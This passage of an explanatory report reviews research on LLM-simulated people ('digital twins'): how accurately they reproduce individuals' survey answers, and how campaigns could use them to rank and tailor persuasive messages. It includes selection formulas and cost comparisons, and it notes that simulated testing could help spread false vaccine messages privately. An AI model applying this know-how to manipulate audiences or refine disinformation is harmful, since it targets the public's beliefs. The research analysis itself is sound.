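Even two-thirds may be too high, because a simulation can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose every question had two possible answers, and everyone gave their usual answer with probability p and the other one when distracted or undecided. Two sittings would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 79.5% when p is about 0.88. A simulation that always gave the person's usual answer would be right 88% of the time, and measured against that ceiling, the best simulation would have closed a little under half the gap. The 88% is only an illustration, because real survey questions often have more than two answers and some people waver more than others, but the true ceiling is probably above 79.5%.

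### How much the model has to know

Surprisingly, the table shows that participants' short self-descriptions helped no more than knowing their age, race and party. Each participant had written a paragraph about their background and personality, much like those used to create the Smallville characters. A paragraph is enough to make a character believable, but apparently it leaves out most of what distinguishes one person's opinions from another's.

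The interviews do better partly because they contain many of the answers or clues to them. Park and colleagues estimate that, even after the screening for duplicates, the transcripts contain the answer to about one scored question in ten, usually in reply to a question about something else. The transcripts give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from careful reading and general knowledge rather than from reproducing how the person thinks.

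A much shorter interview would work nearly as well. When the team randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, equivalent to 96 minutes of a 120-minute interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, about 1,300 words, provided roughly three-quarters of the accuracy that the full interview adds over demographic details alone. When a language model turned each transcript into bullet points, keeping the facts but not the participant's way of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%. Notes on what a person said would therefore be nearly as useful for simulating them as a recording.

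The interviews were better for predicting answers about work, religion, class and well-being, while the survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. Using both added about three points over using either alone.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, can also produce simulations of this quality. Qwen3.5-27B reached 69.0% with the survey answers and interviews in its prompt, about four points behind Claude Opus 5.5. After the team fine-tuned it (trained it further on a specific task), it reached 75.2% and overtook the larger model.

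The fine-tuning used other participants' interviews and surveys together with their answers to the questions the model would be asked, so this method can be used only when many people have already answered the question of interest. The personal data still mattered more than the training. The same model fine-tuned on demographic details alone reached only 62.2%.

### Personality and money

The personality questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When the simulations were based on survey answers and interviews, their scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' real scores, compared with 0.95 when the participants retook the questionnaire themselves.

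This correlation measures how well a simulation reproduces the pattern of one person's five traits, and simulations given only demographic details already reached 0.73. People's patterns are presumably similar, since most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. The average error is more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, the demographic simulations were off by 0.65 points, the same error as predicting the sample average for everyone. The best simulations were off by 0.47 and the retest by 0.30, so personal data closed about half of the gap between the demographic simulations and the retest.

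The economic games went worse. In the dictator game, a participant receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. The others were a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma and the two roles of a trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. The team put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error:

| Prediction | Average error |
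|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Survey answers and interview | 0.29 |
| Sample average for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 0.27 |
| The participant's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

Park and colleagues conclude that no prompted simulation predicted choices better than the sample average does, and the differences among the simulations were not statistically significant. If anything, simulations with survey answers tracked individual choices less closely than those with only demographic details. The fine-tuned model reduced its error to 0.24 by giving nearly everybody the same answer.

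The researchers suspect that interviews reveal the values people profess but not how well people keep to them when money or reputation is at stake. This limits what a persuader could do with a simulated person, because persuaders usually want people to buy, donate or vote, whereas the simulations were good at predicting what people say. However, games among strangers are an unusual kind of behaviour, and a simulation might be better at predicting purchases, especially if it had a record of past purchases.

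### Too tidy to be a population

A simulation can get individuals mostly right and still produce an unrealistic group. For example, if a model always gives each person's most likely answer, it will leave out the unlikely answers that some people really give. Park and colleagues compared the simulated sample with the real one to check for distortions identified in earlier research.

| Measure | Demographic details | Survey answers and interview | Participants |
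|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer to a question, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance from the real distribution of answers, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
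| Lean towards the choice that earns most in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Personal data roughly halves every distortion except the last. The simulations also exaggerate the effects of experimental treatments, which is a problem for anyone who tests messages on them.

The correlations show that views in the demographic simulations are too consistent. Whether someone is liberal or conservative only weakly predicts a real participant's view on any given question, but it strongly predicts a simulated participant's, and 43% of the variation in the simulated answers runs along one dimension. A real conservative might support a higher minimum wage or have no opinion on foreign aid, while the simulated one is more likely to hold the whole set of conservative views. This matters for persuasion because an argument for a higher minimum wage would look less promising when tested on the simulated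 conservative than on the real one.

Fine-tuning reduced the distortions further, closing a median of 69% of the distance to the real sample, compared with 53.5% for prompting alone. The distortions also depend on the model. Given only demographic details, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 narrowed the spread of answers but the older GPT-4o hardly did, so a correction that works for one model may fail for the next.

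Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, found similar distortions when they simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain and asked the simulations about risk, retirement and money. Simulations based on only seven demographic details gave answers that drifted towards the average. They also gave fewer wrong answers and fewer "don't knows" than the real people did on questions of financial literacy and arithmetic. Adding about 175 of each person's survey answers reduced both distortions but did not remove them. The study shares two authors with the American one, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

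A simulated listener with more knowledge than the person it represents could mislead a persuader or a researcher studying persuasion. It might detect the flaw in a bad argument about pensions that would fool the person, or follow a good argument that the person would not understand.

### When the questions are new

The simulations did well on the General Social Survey when they could draw on other survey answers and a broad interview. A harder test is to predict people's answers on subjects that their data barely cover. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. An earlier test of twins built from this dataset had reported 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people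 gave the same answers when asked again. That test had not compared the twins with simulations that used only demographic details.

Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article, and each twin answered the same questions as its human. Accuracy here gives credit for near misses:

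accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who gave higher answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
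| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

More than two hours of questionnaires did not significantly improve accuracy over 14 demographic details, and improved it only a little over a model given no information about the person. The correlations show a clearer benefit, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and the researchers compare it to the one between height and intelligence.

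The twins were no more accurate as a group. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that a persuader could estimate the human average about as well by asking ten real people.

The five distortions in the title are that the twins were too much like the generic model, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and were more rational than people are. The first two bear most directly on whether a twin represents a particular person, and Park and colleagues looked for them in their own data. Their demographic simulations were also too generic. They agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations given survey answers and interviews agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the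 time and with the person 73% of the time. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype of the person.

Adding personal data to demographic details improved the score by twelve percentage points in one study and by almost nothing in the other. Some of the difference comes from scoring, since a formula that gives credit for near misses also favors safe answers near the middle. The choice of model probably contributes too, but the open-weight model's score of 69.0% suggests that model choice can't explain most of the difference.

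The most likely explanation is how closely the data relate to the questions. The American interviews gave the model some basis for about half of the answers it had to predict, and the survey data came from the same survey as the test. A personality questionnaire is much less help in predicting whether someone will share a particular article. Park and colleagues similarly warn that it would not be worth interviewing people about fashion to predict how they exercise.

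If this is right, no general-purpose copy of a person exists yet. A simulation can be quite accurate on subjects close to what the person has talked about, but on other subjects it relies on what is typical of the person's demographic group.

Results from the Netherlands are consistent with this. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel that surveys the same Dutch households year after year. They gave language models the answers 500 people had given before 2023 and had the models predict the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with 34 background details, and 53.1% when the software also retrieved past answers on related subjects, much as Smallville's code retrieved relevant memories. The best result from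 any of the three models was 53.6%.

The models did best on subjects such as family, religion and political values, which change slowly, and worst on questions about leisure, social life and personality. They also predicted people well when their pattern of answers was common and badly when it was rare. This is a weakness for tailored persuasion, which should make the most difference with unusual people, because people with typical opinions can get the same message as everyone else.

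Jia and colleagues also sorted the real respondents into groups with similar answers, and did the same with the simulated ones. On a measure of how well the two groupings matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and data scored about 0, and the other scored 0.13. A campaign that used simulations of voters to divide them into types would end up with the wrong types.

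Polling organisations have tested whether simulated people can match a whole population, which is easier than matching individuals, and the results are also poor. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports tests by the Pew Research Center in which surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially many errors about Republicans and Black adults. The results chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. One would expect these errors from simulated people whose answers vary too little and follow their ideology too closely.

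Errors about particular groups do not seem inevitable, though. In the study of 1,052 adults, agents given demographic details were 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst-predicted one. With survey answers and interviews, the difference fell to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently those groups answered for themselves.

Simulations also seem to be more accurate on questions about which pollsters have already published a lot. The simulated respondents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party voters wanted in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions they missed by up to 12.8 points, and newer models did not help. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and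 so has an interest in this conclusion. But the pattern is plausible, because language models are trained on many articles about Trump's approval rating. They would have no such material for a persuader who wants to test a new argument on a new issue.

### Simulating people who never took part

The American participants consented, gave an interview and received $60. Other projects show that a simulation can use material people have already made public.

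In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) collected 23,536 transcripts of public interviews with 1,000 well-known people in fields such as film, sport, science and business. These people didn't have to do anything for the study, and each had given 11.5 hours of interviews on average, nearly six times as much as an American participant. The researchers tested whether a model could use the oldest 80% of each person's transcripts to answer the questions from the newest 20% as the person had.

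The main comparison used the model GPT-4.1 to simulate 100 people with especially long records. One version of the prompt contained only the person's name. Others added a Wikipedia profile, up to 1,000 earlier questions and answers in chronological order, or the 100 earlier exchanges most similar to the new question.

The interviews improved accuracy, but only slightly for their length. On multiple-choice questions about facts from the interviews, the model scored 85.9% when given only the person's name and 89.3% when also given 1,000 earlier exchanges. The name alone presumably worked so well because the training data included a great deal about these people. A private person's name would provide almost no information, so their own words should help more.

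The long records also reduced the share of answers that contradicted known facts about the person, from 19.9% to 12.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and from 7.1% to 5.7% with GPT-4o. Interviews helped under both judges, but the rates for the same answers differ so much that it is hard to say how accurate the simulations are.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight model on the interviews. It picked up how people talk but contradicted the facts more often than a model given the interviews in its prompt. Fine-tuning could therefore make a simulation better at impersonating someone but worse at predicting what they think and how they will react. The researchers withheld the transcripts, the list of names and the trained models to reduce the risk of misuse.

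Few people have given hours of interviews, but many have written far more online than the 1,300 words left after Park's team deleted four-fifths of a transcript. However, the interviewer asked about family, work, money and politics, whereas someone's posts may all be about one subject, such as football.

Online behaviour reveals private traits. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) cites a study of more than 58,000 volunteers in which Facebook "likes" alone were enough to tell Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. Dahiya's company, Semilattice, builds simulations of people from their public writing. A language model uses this text to infer their demographic details, psychological traits and likely survey answers. The company then groups similar authors and fine-tunes about 400 models, one for each group.

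Dahiya tested the method on small merchants who take card payments in person. It reached an accuracy of 0.775 by the formula that gives credit for near misses. This score is not comparable with the 0.748 of the Columbia-led twin study, because the questions were different and random answers can score above 0.6. A more serious problem is that a language model extracted the "correct" answers from the merchants' own writing, and nobody asked the merchants whether it had read them correctly. The test therefore shows that the simulations can reproduce a model's interpretation of someone's posts. Each simulation also represents a group of similar writers rather than one person.

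Commercial claims go well beyond this evidence. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* advertises anonymised twins of more than 150 million US adults, based on their behaviour, interests and demographic details. Data on that scale clearly exist, but this does not show that they predict individuals any better than a demographic profile does. The twin study suggests that a large amount of data about a person can add very little when it is not about the right subject.

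Predicting how groups will answer doesn't require personal data. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries, such as how one age band answered one question. The model predicts how far a group differs from the national result. On familiar opinion surveys, it predicted the direction of the difference correctly 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model, and was about level with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude was more accurate on questions that were new to Imam's model. About 3.3% of Claude's predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real results, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model.

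Imam founded the company that sells the model and does not disclose the training sources, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result exactly.

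## Choosing messages by trying them on simulated people

A persuader choosing among several messages needs to know only their average effects, which a simulation may rank correctly even if it is wrong about most individuals. The software therefore tests each message in a small simulated experiment. It gives a language model a description of a person, the message and a question, such as how likely the person is to get vaccinated. It repeats this for the whole simulated audience, and also asks the question without the message. The difference between the two average answers is the predicted treatment effect, and the software ranks the messages by it.

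### What simulation saves and what it loses

Tests on real people take time and money. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated responses as cost-effective and nearly instantaneous, but adds that researchers have little guidance on when these responses support valid conclusions about human behaviour.

A simulated test is also private. If a campaign tests a hundred attack messages on real voters, any voter can take a screenshot, complain to the testing company or call a newspaper, and the opponent may learn what is coming. Simulated voters can't do any of this, and a false message about a vaccine can't harm them. This helps researchers who study such messages, but also anyone who plans to spread them.

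Persuaders who test messages on simulated people lose the chance to be surprised by how real people respond. Real people skim, misread, take offence or scroll past, while a language model processes the whole message because it is in the prompt. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a simulated sample has no local knowledge or real stake in the issue. He expects this to matter especially for groups that are poorly represented online and for fast-moving events, which are a common subject of campaign messages.

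### What choosing the best message is worth

The gain depends on how much the messages really differ, how well the simulation predicts those differences and how many messages there are to choose from. Suppose the true effects of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that predicted and true effects have a correlation of ρ. If z is a message's predicted effect, measured in standard deviations above the average prediction, its expected true effect is

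E[true effect | z] = μ + ρσz

The persuader picks the message with the highest z. On average, the highest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution is a number m that depends only on N: 1.03 for four draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The expected true effect of the chosen message is therefore

μ + ρσm

Suppose that messages move people by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point, and that the correlation (ρ) between simulated and real effects is 0.5. The message that scores highest in simulation out of ten should then move people by 2 + 0.5 × 1 × 1.54, or about 2.8 points, and the highest scorer out of 100 by about 3.3 points. With 100 messages, a perfect simulation would pick one that moves people by about 4.5 points, while a useless one would average 2 points, the same as picking at random.

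Adding candidates soon stops helping much. In this example, going from 100 messages to 1,000 adds less than 0.4 points, about as much as raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.65 with no extra messages.

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws. A hundred rewordings of one argument aren't independent, because they probably all work about equally well, which makes σ small. The formula also assumes that the simulation is as accurate about the most promising messages as about the rest. That assumption could easily fail if someone keeps rewriting the winner to raise its score, since some of the changes will exploit quirks of the model that real people don't share. A ρ measured on ordinary messages would then overstate how accurate the simulation is for the rewritten ones.

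### How much real messages differ

Campaigns' own tests provide an estimate of σ. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that the testing company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 people. Swayable randomly assigned each person to watch one of the ads or an unrelated public service announcement, then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had access to every experiment of this kind, including those with disappointing results.

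Measured effects would vary by chance even if all the ads worked equally well, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much of the variation was real. They found a σ of 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in the 2020 congressional and state races, and 0.3 in the 2020 presidential race. (The article's text gives 1.5 for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) The spread is somewhat smaller among ads in the same experiment, which is the relevant figure for a campaign choosing among its own ads. The last two columns below apply the formula to this smaller spread, with a ρ of 0.5.

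| Election | Average effect (points) | σ within an experiment | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.26 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| 2020, congressional and state | 1.18 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.64 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The σ of 1 in the earlier example is thus realistic for 2018 but about three times too high for 2020. For the 2020 congressional and state races, the data are compatible with no real differences among a campaign's ads. Still, the best of 100 ads would be 39% to 70% more effective than the average ad.

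These effects were measured in surveys, on people who had just watched an ad. According to the errata, they are roughly 100 times the effects of advertising in the field, where people pay less attention and have time to forget. If the gain shrinks in the same proportion, choosing the best of 100 presidential ads would win about 40 extra votes for every million people reached. That could decide a very close election, but only for a campaign that can afford to reach millions of people.

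### How well simulations predict effects

The most encouraging evidence on ρ comes from the 70 American survey experiments, involving almost 120,000 people, in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published the full study in *Nature* in 2026. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and compared its answers across conditions.

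GPT-4 does not seem to have succeeded by remembering published results. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished experiments. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, according to Bickley.

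If a ρ of 0.85 held for message testing, the message ranked best of 100 in the first example would yield 4.1 points, close to the 4.5 from a perfect simulation. But the 0.85 comes from pooling experiments on many topics, and a persuader usually wants to rank messages on one topic. It may be easy to predict that a message about an unfamiliar policy will move people more than one about abortion, but hard to predict which of ten messages about the policy will work best.

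A model can fail completely at the second task and still have a high overall correlation. Suppose 85% of the variation in effects is between subjects and 15% is between messages on the same subject. A model that scores every message with the exact average effect for its subject would have an overall correlation of √0.85, or about 0.92, but its ρ would be zero for a persuader with ten messages on one subject.

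Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once and are closer to message testing. The correlations between its predictions and the results were lower, though comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts. A persuader who would otherwise rely on a consultant's judgment might therefore lose little by using a simulation, though neither is necessarily very accurate.

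*The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference a factor makes, and an interaction occurs when that difference depends on another factor, such as the person's age. Simulations therefore seem better at finding one message for everyone than at finding a different message for each group. They may also make tailoring messages to groups look more effective than it is, since simulated samples exaggerate differences between groups, as Smith found.

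The effects of political ads may be especially hard to predict. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants label ads for features that academics and campaign staff expect to matter, such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. They made 39 comparisons to see whether a feature predicted an ad's effect consistently from one set of races to another, and only one comparison showed a consistent relationship. Pushier ads made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 races, but did not consistently affect how people intended to vote.

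The main features together explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the corrected figure in the errata. The researchers obtained that figure, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.6, by fitting the features to results they already had. A language model might detect things that the assistants did not label, such as a good joke. But if what works changes from one election to the next, a model trained on past campaigns will predict effects in the current one poorly.

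### Predicted effects that are too large

The study of 1,052 US adults described in the previous section included five published psychology experiments, on questions such as how a person's perceived intent affects the blame they receive. Both the participants and their simulations took part, so Park and colleagues could compare treatment effects between people and simulations. They measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the experimental groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

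| What the simulation was given | Typical inflation of effects |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 8.2 times |
| Short self-description | 5.8 times |
| Survey answers | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 5.2 times |
| Survey answers and interview | 4.9 times |

Even with the most data, simulated effects were typically almost five times too large, but their correlation with the real effects across the five experiments was 0.92. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that predicted effects were strongly correlated with real ones but too large. In their larger collection, GPT-4's predictions were about twice the size of the real effects.

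One cause of the inflation is that simulated people give answers that are too similar. Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, so a sample with 70% of the real spread would show an effect 1.4 times its real size even if that difference were correct. Much of the inflation must have other causes. One may be that nearly every simulated person moves in the expected direction, while many real people don't react at all.

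Inflation doesn't change a ranking if it is the same for every message. If three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and the simulation multiplies each by 4.9, the third message still ranks first. The correlation doesn't change either, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. The ranking can change only when the simulation inflates some messages more than others. If it multiplies the effect of a moving personal story by eight and that of a dry statistic by two, the story will rank higher even when the statistic is actually three times as persuasive.

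Simulation errors matter more when a persuader also needs to know whether a message is worth sending. In one of the five experiments, the treatment had almost no effect on the real participants (d = 0.04, not statistically significant). Simulations with only demographic details showed a significant effect of 0.23, and those with survey answers showed a significant effect of 0.16 in the opposite direction. Simulations based on interviews correctly showed no significant effect. A persuader using the cheaper simulations could have spent money on a message that does nothing, or wrongly rejected it as counterproductive.

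The correlation of 0.92 also rests on only five data points, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Park and colleagues warn against generalising from so few studies. They had also chosen experiments with effects large enough to detect with about 1,000 people, and the real effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90. Effects that far apart are much easier to rank than a campaign's ads. In the 2020 presidential race, the ads' effects had a standard deviation of 0.33 points, which is less than 0.01 on the same scale.

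A more convincing test would let a simulation choose one message from a large set on a single subject, then show real people that message and others chosen at random or by experts. None of these studies did this, so the ρ of 0.5 in the examples is still an assumption. If the true ρ for similar messages were 0.2, using a simulation to choose the best of 100 presidential ads would gain less than 0.2 points in a survey.

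### A simulated town in a pandemic

Public health agencies also need to know what will change people's minds. Hou, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, built a simulation called VacSim to compare policies against vaccine hesitancy. It has 100 agents whose demographic details follow a US survey with 13 million responses. Each step of the simulation represents a week, in which an agent:

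1. reads news about the pandemic and hears about the current policy and the level of disease,
2. reads posts by other agents and writes one of its own,
3. answers whether it would get vaccinated, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely").

The agents' memory is a simplified version of Smallville's. After reading something, an agent writes down a lesson and rates its importance from 0 to 1. Each lesson's score is its importance plus a recency term that shrinks by half a percent a week, and the five highest-scoring lessons go into the agent's next prompt. Over a typical 20-week run, the recency term falls by less than a tenth, so importance mostly decides what an agent remembers. One alarming news story could stay in the prompt for the whole run. This is a questionable model of people, because the effect of a message on them usually fades.

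The agents' attitudes did not match those of real Americans at first, so the researchers adjusted them. They had each agent state a probability for each of the four answers, then changed the probabilities with a formula:

new Pᵢ = Pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ Pₖ^(1/T)

An agent that favours vaccination might give the four answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, giving a 20% chance of a hesitant answer (1 or 2). Setting T to 2 flattens the distribution and raises that chance to 33%, while setting T to 0.5 sharpens it and lowers the chance to 6%. Hou and colleagues tried six values of T for each language model and looked for the one that brought hesitancy closest to the real starting level of 45%.

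This corrects the simulated population's starting point, but it doesn't test whether the agents respond to a policy as people would. Changing T can also change the size of the response, because T affects how far an agent's answer moves when its probabilities shift.

The researchers tested payments, community ambassadors and vaccine mandates, each in a weak and a strong form, such as payments of $10 and $50. They introduced each policy after five weeks because attitudes swung sharply as soon as the agents began reading the news. Strong policies generally reduced hesitancy more than weak ones, and the difference was clearer with the language model Llama than with Qwen.

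The result is reassuring as a check for obvious errors, but it was predictable without a simulation that $50 would be more persuasive than $10. A health agency is more likely to ask whether to spend a fixed budget on payments or on ambassadors, or which of several leaflets to print. The difference between Llama and Qwen suggests that the answer could depend on the model. Hou and colleagues also found agents whose answers did not fit their demographic profiles, and say the simulation is not meant as definitive policy guidance.

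### Why not test on real people?

Advertisers can already test ads on real people, so simulated audiences may not add much. Before the 2022 election, Swayable alone tested ads in 20 of the 36 closest US House races and in all the closest Senate races. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at $2.50 per participant and calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative ads.

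This objection is strong for video ads. Making one costs about $15,000, by the same paper's estimate, while showing it to 717 people, the average in the presidential experiments, costs about $1,800. A simulation would save only the $1,800. For text, however, testing is the main expense, because a language model can write a hundred messages for almost nothing.

Live tests are also less accurate than one might expect. Even a perfectly run test measures each ad's effect with some random error, which limits its ρ:

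ρ = σ / √(σ² + s²/n)

Here n is the number of people who see each ad, and s is the standard deviation of their answers after adjusting for traits such as party. Judging from the margins of error that Hewitt and colleagues report, s was roughly 35 points in 2018, 24 in the 2020 congressional and state races and 20 in the presidential race. These rough estimates allow a comparison with simulations.

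| Election | People per ad | Approximate ρ of the live test | People per ad needed for a ρ of 0.5 | Cost per ad at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 0.6 | 260 | $650 |
| 2020, congressional and state | 348 | 0.3 | 1,400 | $3,500 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.4 | 1,200 | $3,000 |

A simulation with a ρ of 0.5 would therefore have ranked the 2020 ads at least as well as the campaigns' own tests did. Testing 100 presidential messages on real people with the same accuracy would cost about $300,000.

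The live test still has two advantages over a simulation alone. A campaign can work out how accurate the test is, and it can make the test more accurate by recruiting more people. Adding simulated people brings the average closer to what the model predicts for an infinitely large audience, but it doesn't correct errors in that prediction.

Combining simulation with tests on real people makes more sense than choosing one or the other. A persuader could use simulation to discard most candidate messages, then test the remaining few on real people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes simulated responses as an unreliable replacement for human ones, and mainly studies how to use them alongside real data. Van Loon and Kanopka also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating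 predictions.

Live results can also improve the simulation. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models on data from past experiments, and the models' answers matched the distribution of human answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o's did. When the training included some conditions of a study, predictions for its other conditions improved by 71%. This suggests a campaign could test ten messages on people and use the results to predict how ninety others would do. These gains are in matching the distribution of answers, and the gain in ranking messages, measured by ρ, could be smaller.

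Cheaper testing would help small campaigns more than large ones, which can already pay for live tests. Richer campaigns would still have an advantage, because they can show a better message to more people.

Simulation may matter most to people who can't use a testing company because their messages are false or harmful. To examine this risk, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing set. People who spread false claims can also test them by posting many versions and seeing which get shared. This costs little, but it shows which posts attract attention rather than which change minds, and platforms may notice the accounts before the campaign has settled on its message.

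## Whether fitting a message to one person makes it more persuasive

A campaign that has found the best single message for everyone might do better by sending each person the message that works best on their digital twin. This helps only if people differ in which message persuades them and the simulation can predict those differences.

Suppose a company that sells heat pumps has one message about heating bills and another about the climate. The bills message moves Ana by 4 points and Ben by 2, and the climate message moves Ana by 3 and Ben by 1. Ana is easier to persuade than Ben, but tailoring would not help, because the bills message works better on both. If the climate message moved Ben by 3 points instead, sending it to him and the bills message to Ana would raise the average effect from 3 points to 3.5.

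### What tailoring could add

The effect of message j on person i can be split into four parts:

effect = μ + aⱼ + bᵢ + cᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average effect of all the messages on all the people, aⱼ is how much better message j works than the average message, and bᵢ is how much easier person i is to persuade than the average person. The remainder, cᵢⱼ, is how much larger the effect of message j on person i is than the sum of the other three parts. A persuader who picks one message for everybody needs to predict aⱼ, while tailoring makes use of cᵢⱼ.

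The formula for choosing the best of several messages also works for c. If σₚ is the standard deviation of this personal part and ρₚ is the correlation between its predicted and true values, then

expected gain from tailoring = ρₚσₚm

If σₚ is 0.5 points, ρₚ is 0.3 and there are ten messages (m = 1.54), the gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.54, or about 0.2 points. With a perfect simulation (ρₚ = 1), the gain would be about 0.8 points.

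Even 0.2 is optimistic, because it assumes that the ten messages work equally well on average. Usually one of them is the favourite, and tailoring helps only with people for whom a weaker message makes up the difference. Let A be ρσ for the average part of the effect and C be ρₚσₚ for the personal part. The gain over the best general message is then

m(√(A² + C²) − A)

If the messages' average effects have a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point and the simulation's predictions have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with those effects, A is 0.5 and C is 0.15. Tailoring then adds only 0.03 points. For ads as similar to one another as those in the 2020 presidential race, tailoring adds 0.09 points.

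These inputs are guesses, since nobody seems to have measured ρₚ or σₚ for simulated individuals. σₚ is hard to measure even in real people, because researchers can't observe how the same person would have responded both with and without a message, so they have to compare groups. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites several studies in which political messages moved different demographic groups similarly, which suggests a small σₚ. It also cites one in which targeting beat other strategies, but only on some issues.

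As for ρₚ, Park and colleagues tested their simulations on average treatment effects and say that predicted effects in small subgroups, of which a single person is the smallest, need further evaluation. The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments that bypass these inputs by sending people tailored messages and measuring the results.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages that ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 had written to suit a personality trait or a set of moral values. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, they examined 33 effects of matching a message to its reader. Thirty went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Extraverts, for example, preferred an iPhone ad written for someone "extraverted and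 enthusiastic" to one written for someone "reserved and quiet". Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities made no significant difference.

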